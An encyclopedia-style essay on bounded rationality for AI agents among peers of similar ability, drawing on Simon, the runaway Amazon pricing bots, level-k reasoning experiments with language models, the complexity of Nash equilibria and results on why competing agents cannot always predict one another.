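# Bounded rationality of AI agents among many others of similar speed

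## What bounded rationality is and how it can be relative

Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by the time, information and computation available to the agent. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a firm or a program. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s for people and organisations. It also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), since every program runs on finite data and computing power. Better hardware and training can loosen these limits, but how much they constrain an agent also depends on how hard its surroundings are to predict. If those surroundings consist largely of peer agents, meaning other agents of roughly the same speed and ability, the surroundings may become harder to predict as the agents improve.

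### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In 2011 two Amazon booksellers used simple pricing programs that together raised the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93. The book, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* (1992), was out of print, and used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose lab wanted a spare, found two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. He followed the prices for over a week and worked out the rules behind them, as he recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011), a blog post now kept in the AI Incident Database.

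Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The two multipliers together give 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684, so each full round raised both prices by nearly 27 per cent. After *n* rounds a price that began at *p* stands at *p* × 1.2684ⁿ. The rules and the first price are enough to rebuild the climb:

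| | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Eisen's first look | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| One round later | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| Two rounds later | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| Ten rounds later | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

After two rounds, bordeebook's calculated price is within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw on the page, and after ten rounds it is within $50 of the peak.

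Neither rule was foolish taken alone. Profnath presumably owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a hair. Bordeebook, on Eisen's guess, owned no copy at all. It had far more good ratings than most sellers, could hope that some buyers would pay extra for them, and needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere if an order came in. Had the other price stood still, either rule would have done its job in one step and stopped. But no pair of prices above zero satisfies both rules at once, so with a product above 1 the only way was up. (With a product below 1 the same two programs would have driven the price towards nothing.)

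On 19 April, after somebody noticed the prices, profnath's dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. At one round a day, the climb from $134.97 to the peak takes about 51 days, which gives a rough idea of how long the prices rose without anyone noticing.

One explanation for all this is simple incompetence. Neither program checked whether its price was reasonable, and a ceiling of a few hundred dollars would have prevented the problem. Another explanation is that each program treated its rival's response to its own last move as a fact about the market. If the second explanation is right, a cleverer program has a harder job than it seems, because a cleverer rival will respond in more sophisticated ways.

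### Simon's idea and the agent inside its world

Economists in Simon's day assumed that a decision-maker had near-complete knowledge, ranked every outcome consistently and could compute the best option. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, found no evidence that people perform such computations when their choices are at all complex. He proposed a model in which the agent searches only until it finds an option that is good enough, a procedure he called satisficing. For example, someone selling a house might set an acceptable price of $15,000 and take the first offer of at least that much.

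Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he searched two such positions only for a line leading to a clearly won position, he needed fewer than 100 variations in each. He added that this shortcut works only if clearly won positions make up a good part of all the positions that are in fact won. In a game without that property, the same player would do much worse. The reference article *Bounded rationality* describes Simon's image of a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the mind's limits and the other is the structure of the environment. In this image, a limited mind copes by exploiting regularities that it knows are there.

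An agent's environment includes other agents. Simon (1996) wrote in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that the surroundings to which a firm must adapt consist of the behaviour of other people, firms and markets. How hard it is to adapt depends on the kind of market. Under perfect competition, no single firm can move the price, so each can treat prices as given. When only a few firms compete, each may try to outguess the others, and Simon thought that once more than one does so, even the definition of rational behaviour comes into question. The two booksellers were the only ones offering new copies, but they used rules suited to a market where prices are given. Having many peers therefore need not make an agent's problem harder, and a thousand small traders may be easier to deal with than one rival, as long as their errors cancel out.

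In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute approach the same limit from the theory of ideal agents. They contrast two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, acts on it only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, so she is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Much of the standard theory of rational choice describes Alexei. Its best-known ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and as a result no computer could run AIXI itself.

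Every real AI system is in Emmy's position, and efficient design will not change that. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, survey the standards of rationality that AI researchers have used. For most settings they favour what the computer scientist Stuart Russell called bounded optimality, which an agent meets if it does as well as its computing resources permit. An agent could meet this standard and still fail constantly if its surroundings were complicated enough. When an agent has peers, its surroundings include other agents as complicated as itself.

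### Two hypotheses about rising ability

Suppose AI agents become much more able, all at about the same pace. What happens to their mistakes?

What can be called the steady-world hypothesis holds that mistakes become rarer as AI agents improve, because most of the world stays as hard as it was. A bridge, for example, does not become harder to design because engineers have improved. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reason along these lines in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to very capable AI. They discuss harm that an AI system causes without realising it, such as when an agent that runs a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. One remedy they list is to make the AI more capable. They expect severe harm from such mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from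 misuse or from systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent.

The moving-world hypothesis holds that peers make the world harder at the same rate as the agent improves, so its competence relative to its surroundings stays the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how most learning methods work. They improve an agent's behaviour on past data, which is a poor guide when the other agents are also learning. Shah and colleagues also allow for this by setting apart "structural risks", harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems and that nobody could have prevented by correcting just one of them. A more capable grid operator would not remedy these harms. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan, largely because the remedies often require new norms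 or institutions that a single developer cannot supply.

A crude piece of algebra makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *a* stand for the ability that all the agents share, and let *s* be the share of an agent's difficulties that comes from its peers. The remaining difficulties have a fixed size *d*. The difficulty that peers create grows in proportion to their ability, as *k* × *a*. The agent's margin over its surroundings is then

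*a* − [(1 − *s*)*d* + *ska*] = (1 − *sk*)*a* − (1 − *s*)*d*.

If *s* is small, the margin widens as ability rises, much as the steady-world hypothesis predicts. If peers account for all of the difficulty (*s* = 1) and become harder to deal with at the same rate as their ability grows (*k* = 1), the margin stays the same. If the combined behaviour of many peers becomes harder to predict faster than any one of them becomes more able, *k* exceeds 1, and the margin can shrink even when much of the world doesn't change. With *k* = 3, it shrinks when peers account for more than a third of the difficulty. Ability is not a single number, and nobody has measured *s* or *k* for a real environment. But the hypotheses differ in the values they assume for *s* and *k*, and both values could well differ between a chemistry laboratory and a stock exchange.

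### Three yardsticks for competence among peers

"Competence" can mean at least three things when other agents are involved, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

The most obvious measure is how well an agent predicts what the others will do. Another is how close it comes to its best response, the action with the highest payoff given what the others do. Researchers often measure this by regret, which is how much higher the agent's payoff would have been with the best single fixed action, given the moves the others actually made. The last is whether the agents avoid outcomes bad for all of them, such as a collision, a price war that ruins every seller, or a market breakdown like the one in US shares on 6 May 2010.

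In rock-paper-scissors, a player can best-respond to an opponent without being able to forecast the opponent's next move. If both players choose each move at random with probability one third, neither can forecast the other better than chance, and neither can gain by playing differently. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the game becomes paradoxical without randomness, because two players cannot both predict each other and both win.

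In the Prisoners' Dilemma, agents can predict each other correctly and choose their best responses, yet still do badly. Suppose two players who cooperate earn 2 each, and two who are aggressive lose 1 each. If only one is aggressive, the aggressor earns 3 and the cooperator loses 3. Aggression gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so it is the best response in a single round. Two players who both understand this will predict each other perfectly and have no regret, but each will lose 1 when they could have earned 2. Simon cites a result by the economist Roy Radner that cooperation can be stable if the players seek a satisfactory payoff rather than the highest one, so more rationality is not always better by this measure.

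The reverse also happens. In market experiments that Simon describes, simulated sellers knew only the lowest price they should accept, and simulated buyers only the highest they should pay. They made no forecasts, yet their markets moved towards the price at which supply meets demand almost as fast as markets of fully rational traders.

| | Do the agents forecast each other well? | Does each play a best response? | Do they avoid a bad result for all? |
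|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors at equilibrium | No | Yes | The game has none |
| Prisoners' Dilemma, both aggressive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Very simple traders in a laboratory market | They do not try | No | Yes, supply meets demand |

The difference matters for the moving-world hypothesis, which is trivially true of some contests. In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses add up to zero, so the average gain is zero however skilful the players are. Equally matched players can each expect that average. But accidents are not zero-sum. In a race of twenty cars, the average finishing place is 10.5 however good the drivers are, but every driver can have fewer crashes from year to year. Evidence that equally matched agents never get ahead of one another is therefore of little use in predicting whether they will have fewer accidents.

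### Competence and catastrophe

The question matters most for accidents, because some people argue that an AI system able to cause a catastrophe would be too competent to cause one by accident. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports part of this argument. It describes a program that maintains the software of an energy grid. If the program acted at random, it would do little damage, because even writing a change that the operators accepted would take real skill. The danger the paper proves, under stated conditions, comes from a very capable agent that pursues a slightly wrong objective with great success. But the capable agent in its model, like Alexei, knows the true environment when it chooses its plan, so it cannot cause an accident by misunderstanding the world. If the moving-world hypothesis is right, agents among their peers never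 have that knowledge.

There is also some evidence that AI models can be both capable and erratic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits the errors of advanced AI models into a consistent part and a part that varies at random from one attempt to the next. The random share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting, and in several settings it was higher in larger models than in smaller ones. The paper predicts that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. However, a model whose errors are mostly random may still make far fewer errors in total, and a low enough total would be compatible with the steady-world hypothesis.

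## The cost of modelling many agents as large as oneself

An agent could, in principle, predict what its peers will do by simulating each of them. Suppose it and each of its *N* peers have computing power *c*. Simulating one peer in real time takes about *c*, so simulating all of them takes about *N* × *c*. Even if the agent used all its computing power for prediction and left none for deciding what to do, it could complete only 1/*N* of the task, or 2 per cent with 50 peers.

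Giving every agent faster hardware doesn't change this fraction, because *c* / (*N* × *c*) = 1/*N* for any *c*. A fixed job, such as checking a bridge design, does get quicker as *c* rises. The simulation budget is therefore the simplest case for the moving-world hypothesis. Extra time helps a little, since an agent with an hour to prepare for one minute of action could simulate that minute for 60 peers, but the peers have the same hour to prepare.

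A person can predict that a car will stop at a red light without simulating the driver's brain. A rough model learnt from watching takes far less computation than a simulation and is often good enough, but it may fail in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its usual patients. If the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, an observer who has seen everything the AI did, and every result, still cannot tell which treatment it will prefer. One model of the disease that fits all the data implies that the first treatment will now succeed in 20% of cases and the second in 80%. Another model fits equally well but implies 80% for the first and 40% for the second, and the observer doesn't know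 which model the AI holds. Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out some choices, which is easier if the new circumstance was already common in the old data. Rough models of other agents should therefore work best in familiar circumstances.

### When the peers are modelling back

The budget so far applies only if peers ignore the agent. If they don't, prediction leads to a regress. Agent A wants to predict agent B, but B's move depends on what B expects of A. So A's model of B must include B's model of A, which must include A's model of B, and so on without end. Cutting the chain off makes it finite, but it can still require many models. With ten others to consider separately, one level of reasoning takes 10 models, two levels take 100, and three levels take 1,000, so that at three levels each model gets a thousandth of the budget.

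Game theorists describe such shortened chains as level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and each further level does the same to the one below. The standard test is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) sets out the recursion. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, and a level-*k* player guesses

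50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

which gives 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for the first three levels and about 0.9 for the tenth. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess zero. This game is unusually kind to the reasoner, because all the other players collapse into one average and the chain never branches.

A player who guesses zero is nevertheless likely to lose. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first guesses clustered near 37 in the economist Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment. Two thirds of 37 is about 25, so a player who reasoned ten levels deep would have lost to one who reasoned two levels deep. A player needs to be one step ahead of the others, so it must know how deeply they reason. The others may also reason to different depths. If half of them are at level 0 and half at level 1, the average guess is 41.7 and the target is 27.8.

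### How well language models judge one another's depth

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reason deeply enough for this game, but they have trouble judging how deeply others reason. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models to play it 50 times each against humans, against "other AI models" and against "AI models like you". For 21 of them, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI. Kim interprets the difference as a form of self-awareness, but it could equally be a learnt association between "AI" and "rational".

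The study had no real opponents, so it couldn't score guesses, but its data allow a rough check. The other seven models were mostly older or smaller, and their median guesses against AI opponents add up to 133. If all 28 models had played in one game, the average would have been 4.75 and the target about 3.2, even if the 21 had all guessed zero. One of the seven typically guessed 3, and it would have beaten every model that played the equilibrium. The more advanced models had overestimated how deeply some other AI models reason.

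People make this mistake too. The experiment in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) matched human subjects with ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both guessed 50. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a survey of such experiments, reports that people choose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) reports a more careful test. Zhang and Sarkar worried that models might remember famous games, so they built or altered four games in which each depth of reasoning, up to nine or ten levels, leads to a different move. In one, a player asks for an amount between 50 and 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent (or 8 for asking exactly 1 less). A level-0 player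 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Zhang and Sarkar either told four recent models how deeply the opponent reasoned or gave them only 30 of its past moves. The table shows how often the models chose the correct move, from the worst model to the best. The results for past moves are for the least noisy opponents.

| Game | Told the opponent's depth | Given 30 past moves |
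|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| The same idea with five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Splitting a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Among models told the opponent's depth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always scored lowest. Its individual steps were sound, but it tended to stop one level short. When the models had to work out the depth themselves, accuracy fell sharply in two of the games. Most errors in the auction were off by one level, while in the demand game the models were rarely close. They did better when their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected of them. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for instance, was right 21 per cent of the time when it did this and 10 per cent when it did not. This was an easy version of the problem, since each opponent had one fixed depth and never reacted.

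Over repeated rounds, models may also fail to revise their estimates. Teo tested an older family, Qwen 2.5, in a game where four players put tokens into a common pot. Each token returns 0.4 to every player, so a player always earns more by keeping it. Human contributions fall over ten rounds as people learn what the others are doing. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and the models kept contributing even when Teo announced the last round. Larger models started from a deeper level but stuck to it just as firmly. Teo cites a broader benchmark of 25 models in which cooperation collapsed in the final round, so this rigidity may not extend beyond the family he tested.

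The weakness also shows in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing how their opponents divide theirs. No division is best against all others, so success depends on anticipating opponents. Humans beat the strategies that language models submitted to the tournament in *Not Yet* (2026).

### Crises without news

If every agent cuts its reasoning short somewhere, the errors may cancel out or they may add up. Evans and Prokopenko (2022), in *Bounded strategic reasoning explains crisis emergence in multi-agent market games*, simulated 100 agents who decide each round whether to enter a market. Entering pays only if the number of entrants stays below some capacity, say 60. (The game is a relative of the minority game, in which whoever is on the smaller side wins.)

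No single depth of reasoning works if everyone shares it. Naive agents enter whenever entering would have been worthwhile in the last round, so all 100 would enter after a quiet round and none after a crowded one. Agents one level up foresee the rush and stay out, which leaves the market empty if all agents reason at that level. The agents in the simulation therefore differ in how deeply they reason. Each has a stock of processing power that shrinks by a fixed factor with every further level, and the agent stops reasoning once the remainder falls below a threshold. With a stock of 8, a factor of one half and a threshold of 1, an agent spends 8, 4, 2 and 1 on successive levels and then falls back on its prior belief. The stocks grow from round to round, faster for some agents than for others.

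On average, attendance settled close to capacity, but it sometimes swung sharply. Evans and Prokopenko defined a crisis as a change in attendance more than three standard deviations from the historical average. A normal distribution would put 0.3 per cent of changes in that range, and agents who acted at random produced about that many. For the reasoning agents, the share was between 0.7 and 2.3 per cent, depending on the capacity, although nothing outside the market had changed. Swings in attendance tended to follow changes in the diversity of the agents' processing power. Large swings persisted when the agents became alike and died down once different rates of learning had made them diverse again.

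The simulation shows that limited depth is enough to cause crises, though it isn't the only possible cause. A comparison group of agents did not reason about each other and simply picked whichever forecasting rule had worked best in the past. They also had more crises than a normal distribution predicts, and at capacities of 30 and 40 per cent they had nearly as many as the reasoning agents, or more. The model also has no prices, so no agent can go bankrupt.

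### Is an equilibrium easier to find than a forecast?

Agents might avoid the regress by computing an equilibrium, where each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'. Every finite game has one if the players may randomise. However, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou's *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* gives evidence that agents in some games would take prohibitively long to find one.

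Finding a Nash equilibrium has been proved complete for a class of problems called PPAD. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes the class as problems for which a particular combinatorial principle guarantees a solution. An example is a maze in which every room has at most one way in and one way out. Someone who starts in a room with a way out but no way in must eventually reach a dead end, so a dead end exists. But if the maze has 2ⁿ rooms and each room shows only the next door, walking there may take an astronomical number of steps. "Complete" means that a fast general method for finding equilibria would also solve this maze and every other problem in the class. The more familiar label, NP-complete, doesn't fit because it applies to yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes, as *Why Philosophers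 Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains.

According to the lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the first proof that Nash equilibria are hard to compute was for games with four players, and later work reduced the number to two. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) also showed that even very close approximations are hard to find unless every problem in PPAD is easy.

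This matters for a population of agents because, if agents always settled into equilibrium quickly, simulating them would be a fast way to find equilibria. So if PPAD problems are hard, there are games in which no population settles quickly, however clever its members.

The theorem shows that a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, but nobody has proved that no such method exists. The result is about the worst case, and some large families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, can be solved quickly. An agent that already knows what the others will do doesn't need to find an equilibrium, since it can compare the payoffs of its own actions. The theorem also doesn't imply that agents who fail to reach an equilibrium will be harmed.

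A rough equilibrium, in which players could gain only a little by switching, might also be enough. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, fast methods for two players now guarantee that neither could gain more than about 0.31, a figure cited by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. But Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that when the allowed gain is below some fixed level, the time needed grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the number of actions, assuming a version of the exponential time hypothesis that applies to PPAD. Ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2, that is 65,536 steps for 16 actions and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 256.

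In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the original exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of short logical conditions, takes time exponential in the number of variables *n*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 to the power of a multiple of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is only slightly less than exponential. It shows that many results built on the old hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, if an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990 is true.

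The refutation doesn't affect the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues, which translates one problem into another without relying on the hypothesis. Rubinstein's bound is also unaffected. Deng and colleagues point out that the PPAD version of the hypothesis already allows for savings as small as the new ones, so the refutation doesn't directly contradict it. The refutation does undermine a result in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, by Braverman, Ko and Weinstein. That result, about approximate equilibria that are also good for the players as a group, may still hold in a slightly weaker form.

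Other work in 2026 strengthened the case for hardness. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showed under two assumptions that halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the exponent in the running time. OpenAI has since proved one of these assumptions, known as PCP for PPAD. Deng and colleagues showed that even a standard as lax as "nobody could gain more than 0.99" is hard to meet in games with enough players, assuming the PPAD version of the hypothesis. It remains hard if only a small fraction of the players have to meet it.

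### Predicting only the total

An agent often needs to predict only the total of its peers' actions, although the argument so far assumes it must know what each peer will do. Someone deciding whether to enter a market cares how many others will enter, and a seller of shares cares how much the rest will sell between them. Totals can be easy to predict even when individual actions are not, and estimating a total takes far less computation than running *N* simulations. Evans and Prokopenko themselves cite a proof that very large numbers of agents with no intelligence can fill a market to its capacity through the law of large numbers.

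If each of *N* agents acts with probability one half, *N*/2 of them act on average. If they decide independently, the standard deviation of the total is √*N*/2, which is 1/√*N* of the average. That is 10 per cent for 100 agents and 1 per cent for 10,000. The larger crowd's total is therefore easier to predict relative to its average, although simulating the crowd takes a hundred times as much computation.

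Now suppose the decisions of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the total gains a term for every pair, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. The standard deviation as a share of the average becomes

√[(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*].

| Number of agents | Independent | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 32% |

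With a correlation of 0.1, adding 9,900 agents makes almost no difference to the uncertainty. The crowd's total, relative to its size, is about as uncertain as that of ten independent agents, however large the crowd is. A correlation this weak is hard to notice between any two agents.

Whether the reply works therefore depends on how correlated peers are, and the correlation might be high for AI agents that share a developer, training data or a source of news. The reply also fails where one particular peer matters. A driver joining a motorway needs to know what the next car will do, which he can't work out from average traffic flow. Rare shocks pose a similar problem. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, note that interactions can amplify or dampen a disturbance. Researchers may then know the overall statistics of a system's responses without being able to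 predict how strongly it will respond to a single disturbance, which matters to anyone trying to prevent an accident.

### Copies and readable code

Correlation has one advantage, because an agent whose peers are alike can model all of them by modelling one. The 32 per cent in the table is the uncertainty of an observer who can't see what the agents have in common. An agent that is a copy of its peers might find what they share by examining itself. It would ask what it would do in their place, which would take one simulation instead of *N*.

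This works only if the copies are in the same situation and respond to it in the same way. Two copies of a trading program may act differently if they have different holdings or different recent messages, so the agent has to know what each of them has seen. Even copies with identical inputs may respond differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Kim found that when a model answered the same question repeatedly, its guesses often split between zero and some quite different number. Telling models that their opponents were "like you" lowered their guesses only slightly more than telling them the opponents were AI.

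Perfect self-prediction can also be useless. If 100 exact copies of an agent are in the market with room for 60, each knows that the others will do whatever it does, so either they all enter and overcrowd the market or they all stay out and leave it empty. The copies do better by making themselves less predictable to one another. If each enters with probability 0.6, using separate random numbers, an average of 60 enter, with a standard deviation of about 5.

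An agent might instead read its peers' code, which works well for simple programs. If either Amazon bookseller had seen the other's pricing rule, it could have worked out with one multiplication where the price of the fly book was heading. Large AI models are harder to predict this way because their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. The surest way to find out what these will do with a given input is to run them, which again takes *c* per peer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell from a program's code whether it will ever stop. Programs with deadlines do stop, but if A's program runs B's to see what it does, and B's runs A's, both may run out of time without an answer.

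Reading a peer's code can still help when the agent needs to check one simple property. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, a program could cooperate only with programs whose text is identical to its own. Two such programs would cooperate safely without simulating each other, but a harmless change to a single line would end the cooperation. The agent must also be sure that the code it reads is the code the peer is running, and it still lacks the peer's private data and random numbers. If the peer keeps learning, the code may be out of date within hours.

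## How learning agents spoil one another's predictions

An agent with enough computing power to simulate a peer may still fail to predict it, because the peer may react to the forecast. Faster hardware doesn't obviously remove this problem.

### Agents that do the opposite

Suppose a box flashes red when told it will flash green, and green when told it will flash red. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls this a counterpredictive device and notes that it is easy to build. A forecaster that has to tell the box its forecast will always be wrong. More computing power doesn't help, because the box acts after it receives the forecast.

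The box obeys the laws of physics and isn't random. According to Ismael, only the complete state of a deterministic world fixes what happens next, and nothing inside the world can know that it has the complete state. The forecaster fails only because it has to give its forecast first, while an engineer who sees the circuit and overhears the forecast can say exactly which light will come on.

Keeping the forecast secret doesn't always solve the problem. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a chooser who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option it gets. The chooser knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it. If this information implied that the chooser would take option *m*, the chooser would work that out and take something else. So the information implies either a false forecast or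 no forecast at all.

The chooser must be fast enough to copy the predictor's reasoning before acting. A much slower agent couldn't do this, but one of similar speed might, and doubling the speed of both wouldn't change this. To that extent, the argument supports the moving-world hypothesis.

It holds only under narrow conditions, though. A predictor with private data can still succeed, and Scriven advises such a predictor to save the data for an occasion when a lot is at stake, since each use helps the other side guess what the predictor knows. Vague forecasts can also succeed. For example, if the chooser has 100 options, a predictor can be fairly confident that the chooser won't take the last one.

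Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct forecast by allowing for how voters will respond to it. Scriven replied that this fails if the response jumps at some point. Suppose 52 per cent of voters favour a candidate, but 5 per cent of the electorate will desert her as soon as a poll says she will win. A forecast above 50 per cent then produces a vote of 47 per cent, and a forecast of 50 or less produces 52, so every published forecast is wrong. If only 1 per cent would desert her, a forecast of 51 would come true.

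### Two players who cannot both be right

Competition can give agents a reason to defy forecasts, though few want to do so for its own sake. In the game of matching pennies, players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match and loses a dollar to B if they don't, so B does best by doing the opposite of what A expects. As in rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probability. Each player then knows the other's probabilities, and no better forecast is possible.

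Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that even this kind of prediction fails when players don't know each other's payoffs. In their example, the players play once a day, and the loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall. Each player knows only their own tastes. For ten days player B has alternated between tails and heads, so tails seems to be next.

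A forecasts that B will play tails and, being rational, plays tails for certain. But if B is a good predictor, she foresees this and plays heads, so A's forecast is wrong. At least one forecast is wrong whenever the forecasts lead both players to a definite move, because one of them would gain by switching. Both can be right only if at least one of them intends to randomise and the other expects it.

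A perfectly rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose B values every prize at 1 except the coke, which she values at 1.03. She wins the coke if she plays tails and A plays heads. If *p* is the probability that A plays heads, she is indifferent when

1 − 2*p* = 1.03*p* − (1 − *p*),

which gives *p* ≈ 49.6 per cent. At 49.5 or 49.7 per cent she would play one side for certain. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given day, so B can hold only finitely many forecasts. Her tastes could take any value in a continuous range, and the chance that they make her exactly indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero. On any given day, therefore, at least one player's forecast is bad.

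That argument covers players who care only about today's round. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who plan ahead:

- The basic game is zero-sum, has two players, and has only equilibria in which both players use all their actions. Nature then adds a small random amount to each payoff, once, before play begins.
- Suppose both players predicted well for many rounds in a row. Each could secure roughly zero by randomising, and their gains add up to roughly zero, so neither could expect to earn much more than that.
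- If one player hardly ever used some action, the other would foresee this and earn clearly more than zero. So both must randomise throughout the stretch.
- To randomise for that long, a player must be indifferent between repeating one action every round and repeating another. This holds for a set of payoffs that has probability zero.

The result is that, for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the others, and play never settles near an equilibrium. This holds for any way of learning from observed moves. For other kinds of games, Foster and Young prove only that this failure has some chance of happening if the random additions to the payoffs can be large.

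The proof depends heavily on perfect rationality. If A randomises equally, B's taste for coke makes tails worth 0.015 more to her than heads. If she flipped a fair coin anyway, she would lose less than a cent a round and A could predict her probabilities exactly. Agents that ignore tiny advantages may therefore be easier to predict than agents that pursue every one. Greater ability might make peers less predictable in this way, but they could apparently avoid the problem by forgoing very small gains.

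An outside observer may also see a pattern that the players miss. Under a rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each action as often as it has in the past, and chooses its best response to that. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails each approach one half, even though the players never learn to predict each other's next move.

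### A grain of truth

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved a much more hopeful result. Their players are Bayesian: each starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might be using and updates them as the game goes on. The result requires what Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. The players then learn to predict one another, and their play approaches an equilibrium.

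*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case that meets this condition. Two players repeat the Prisoners' Dilemma, and each believes the other is using a "grim trigger" strategy. A player using this strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. If a player thinks its opponent will probably start defecting in round 50, its best response may be to start in round 49, which is also a grim trigger. The players' best responses therefore stay within the set of strategies they consider possible.

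Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias. After almost any history of play, a player's estimate of the bias makes one side look slightly better, and the player chooses that side for certain. Neither player is tossing a coin, so each player's beliefs ruled out the other's actual strategy from the start. The economist John Nachbar argued that this is normal in such games. He proved that, in many of them, no set of strategies can let players learn to predict each other, contain a near-best response for each player, and meet some other natural requirements.

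For more than twenty years, no one found a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, built one using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. Programs can ask the oracle how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program also consults the oracle. A program could try to defeat the oracle by asking whether it is more likely to output *a* or *b*, then outputting the less likely one according to the answer. The oracle answers such a question at random, with equal probability, so the program outputs *a* half the time and *b* half the time, and neither answer is wrong. The oracle's probabilities are therefore correct even for a counterpredictive agent, though they don't reveal which output will come next.

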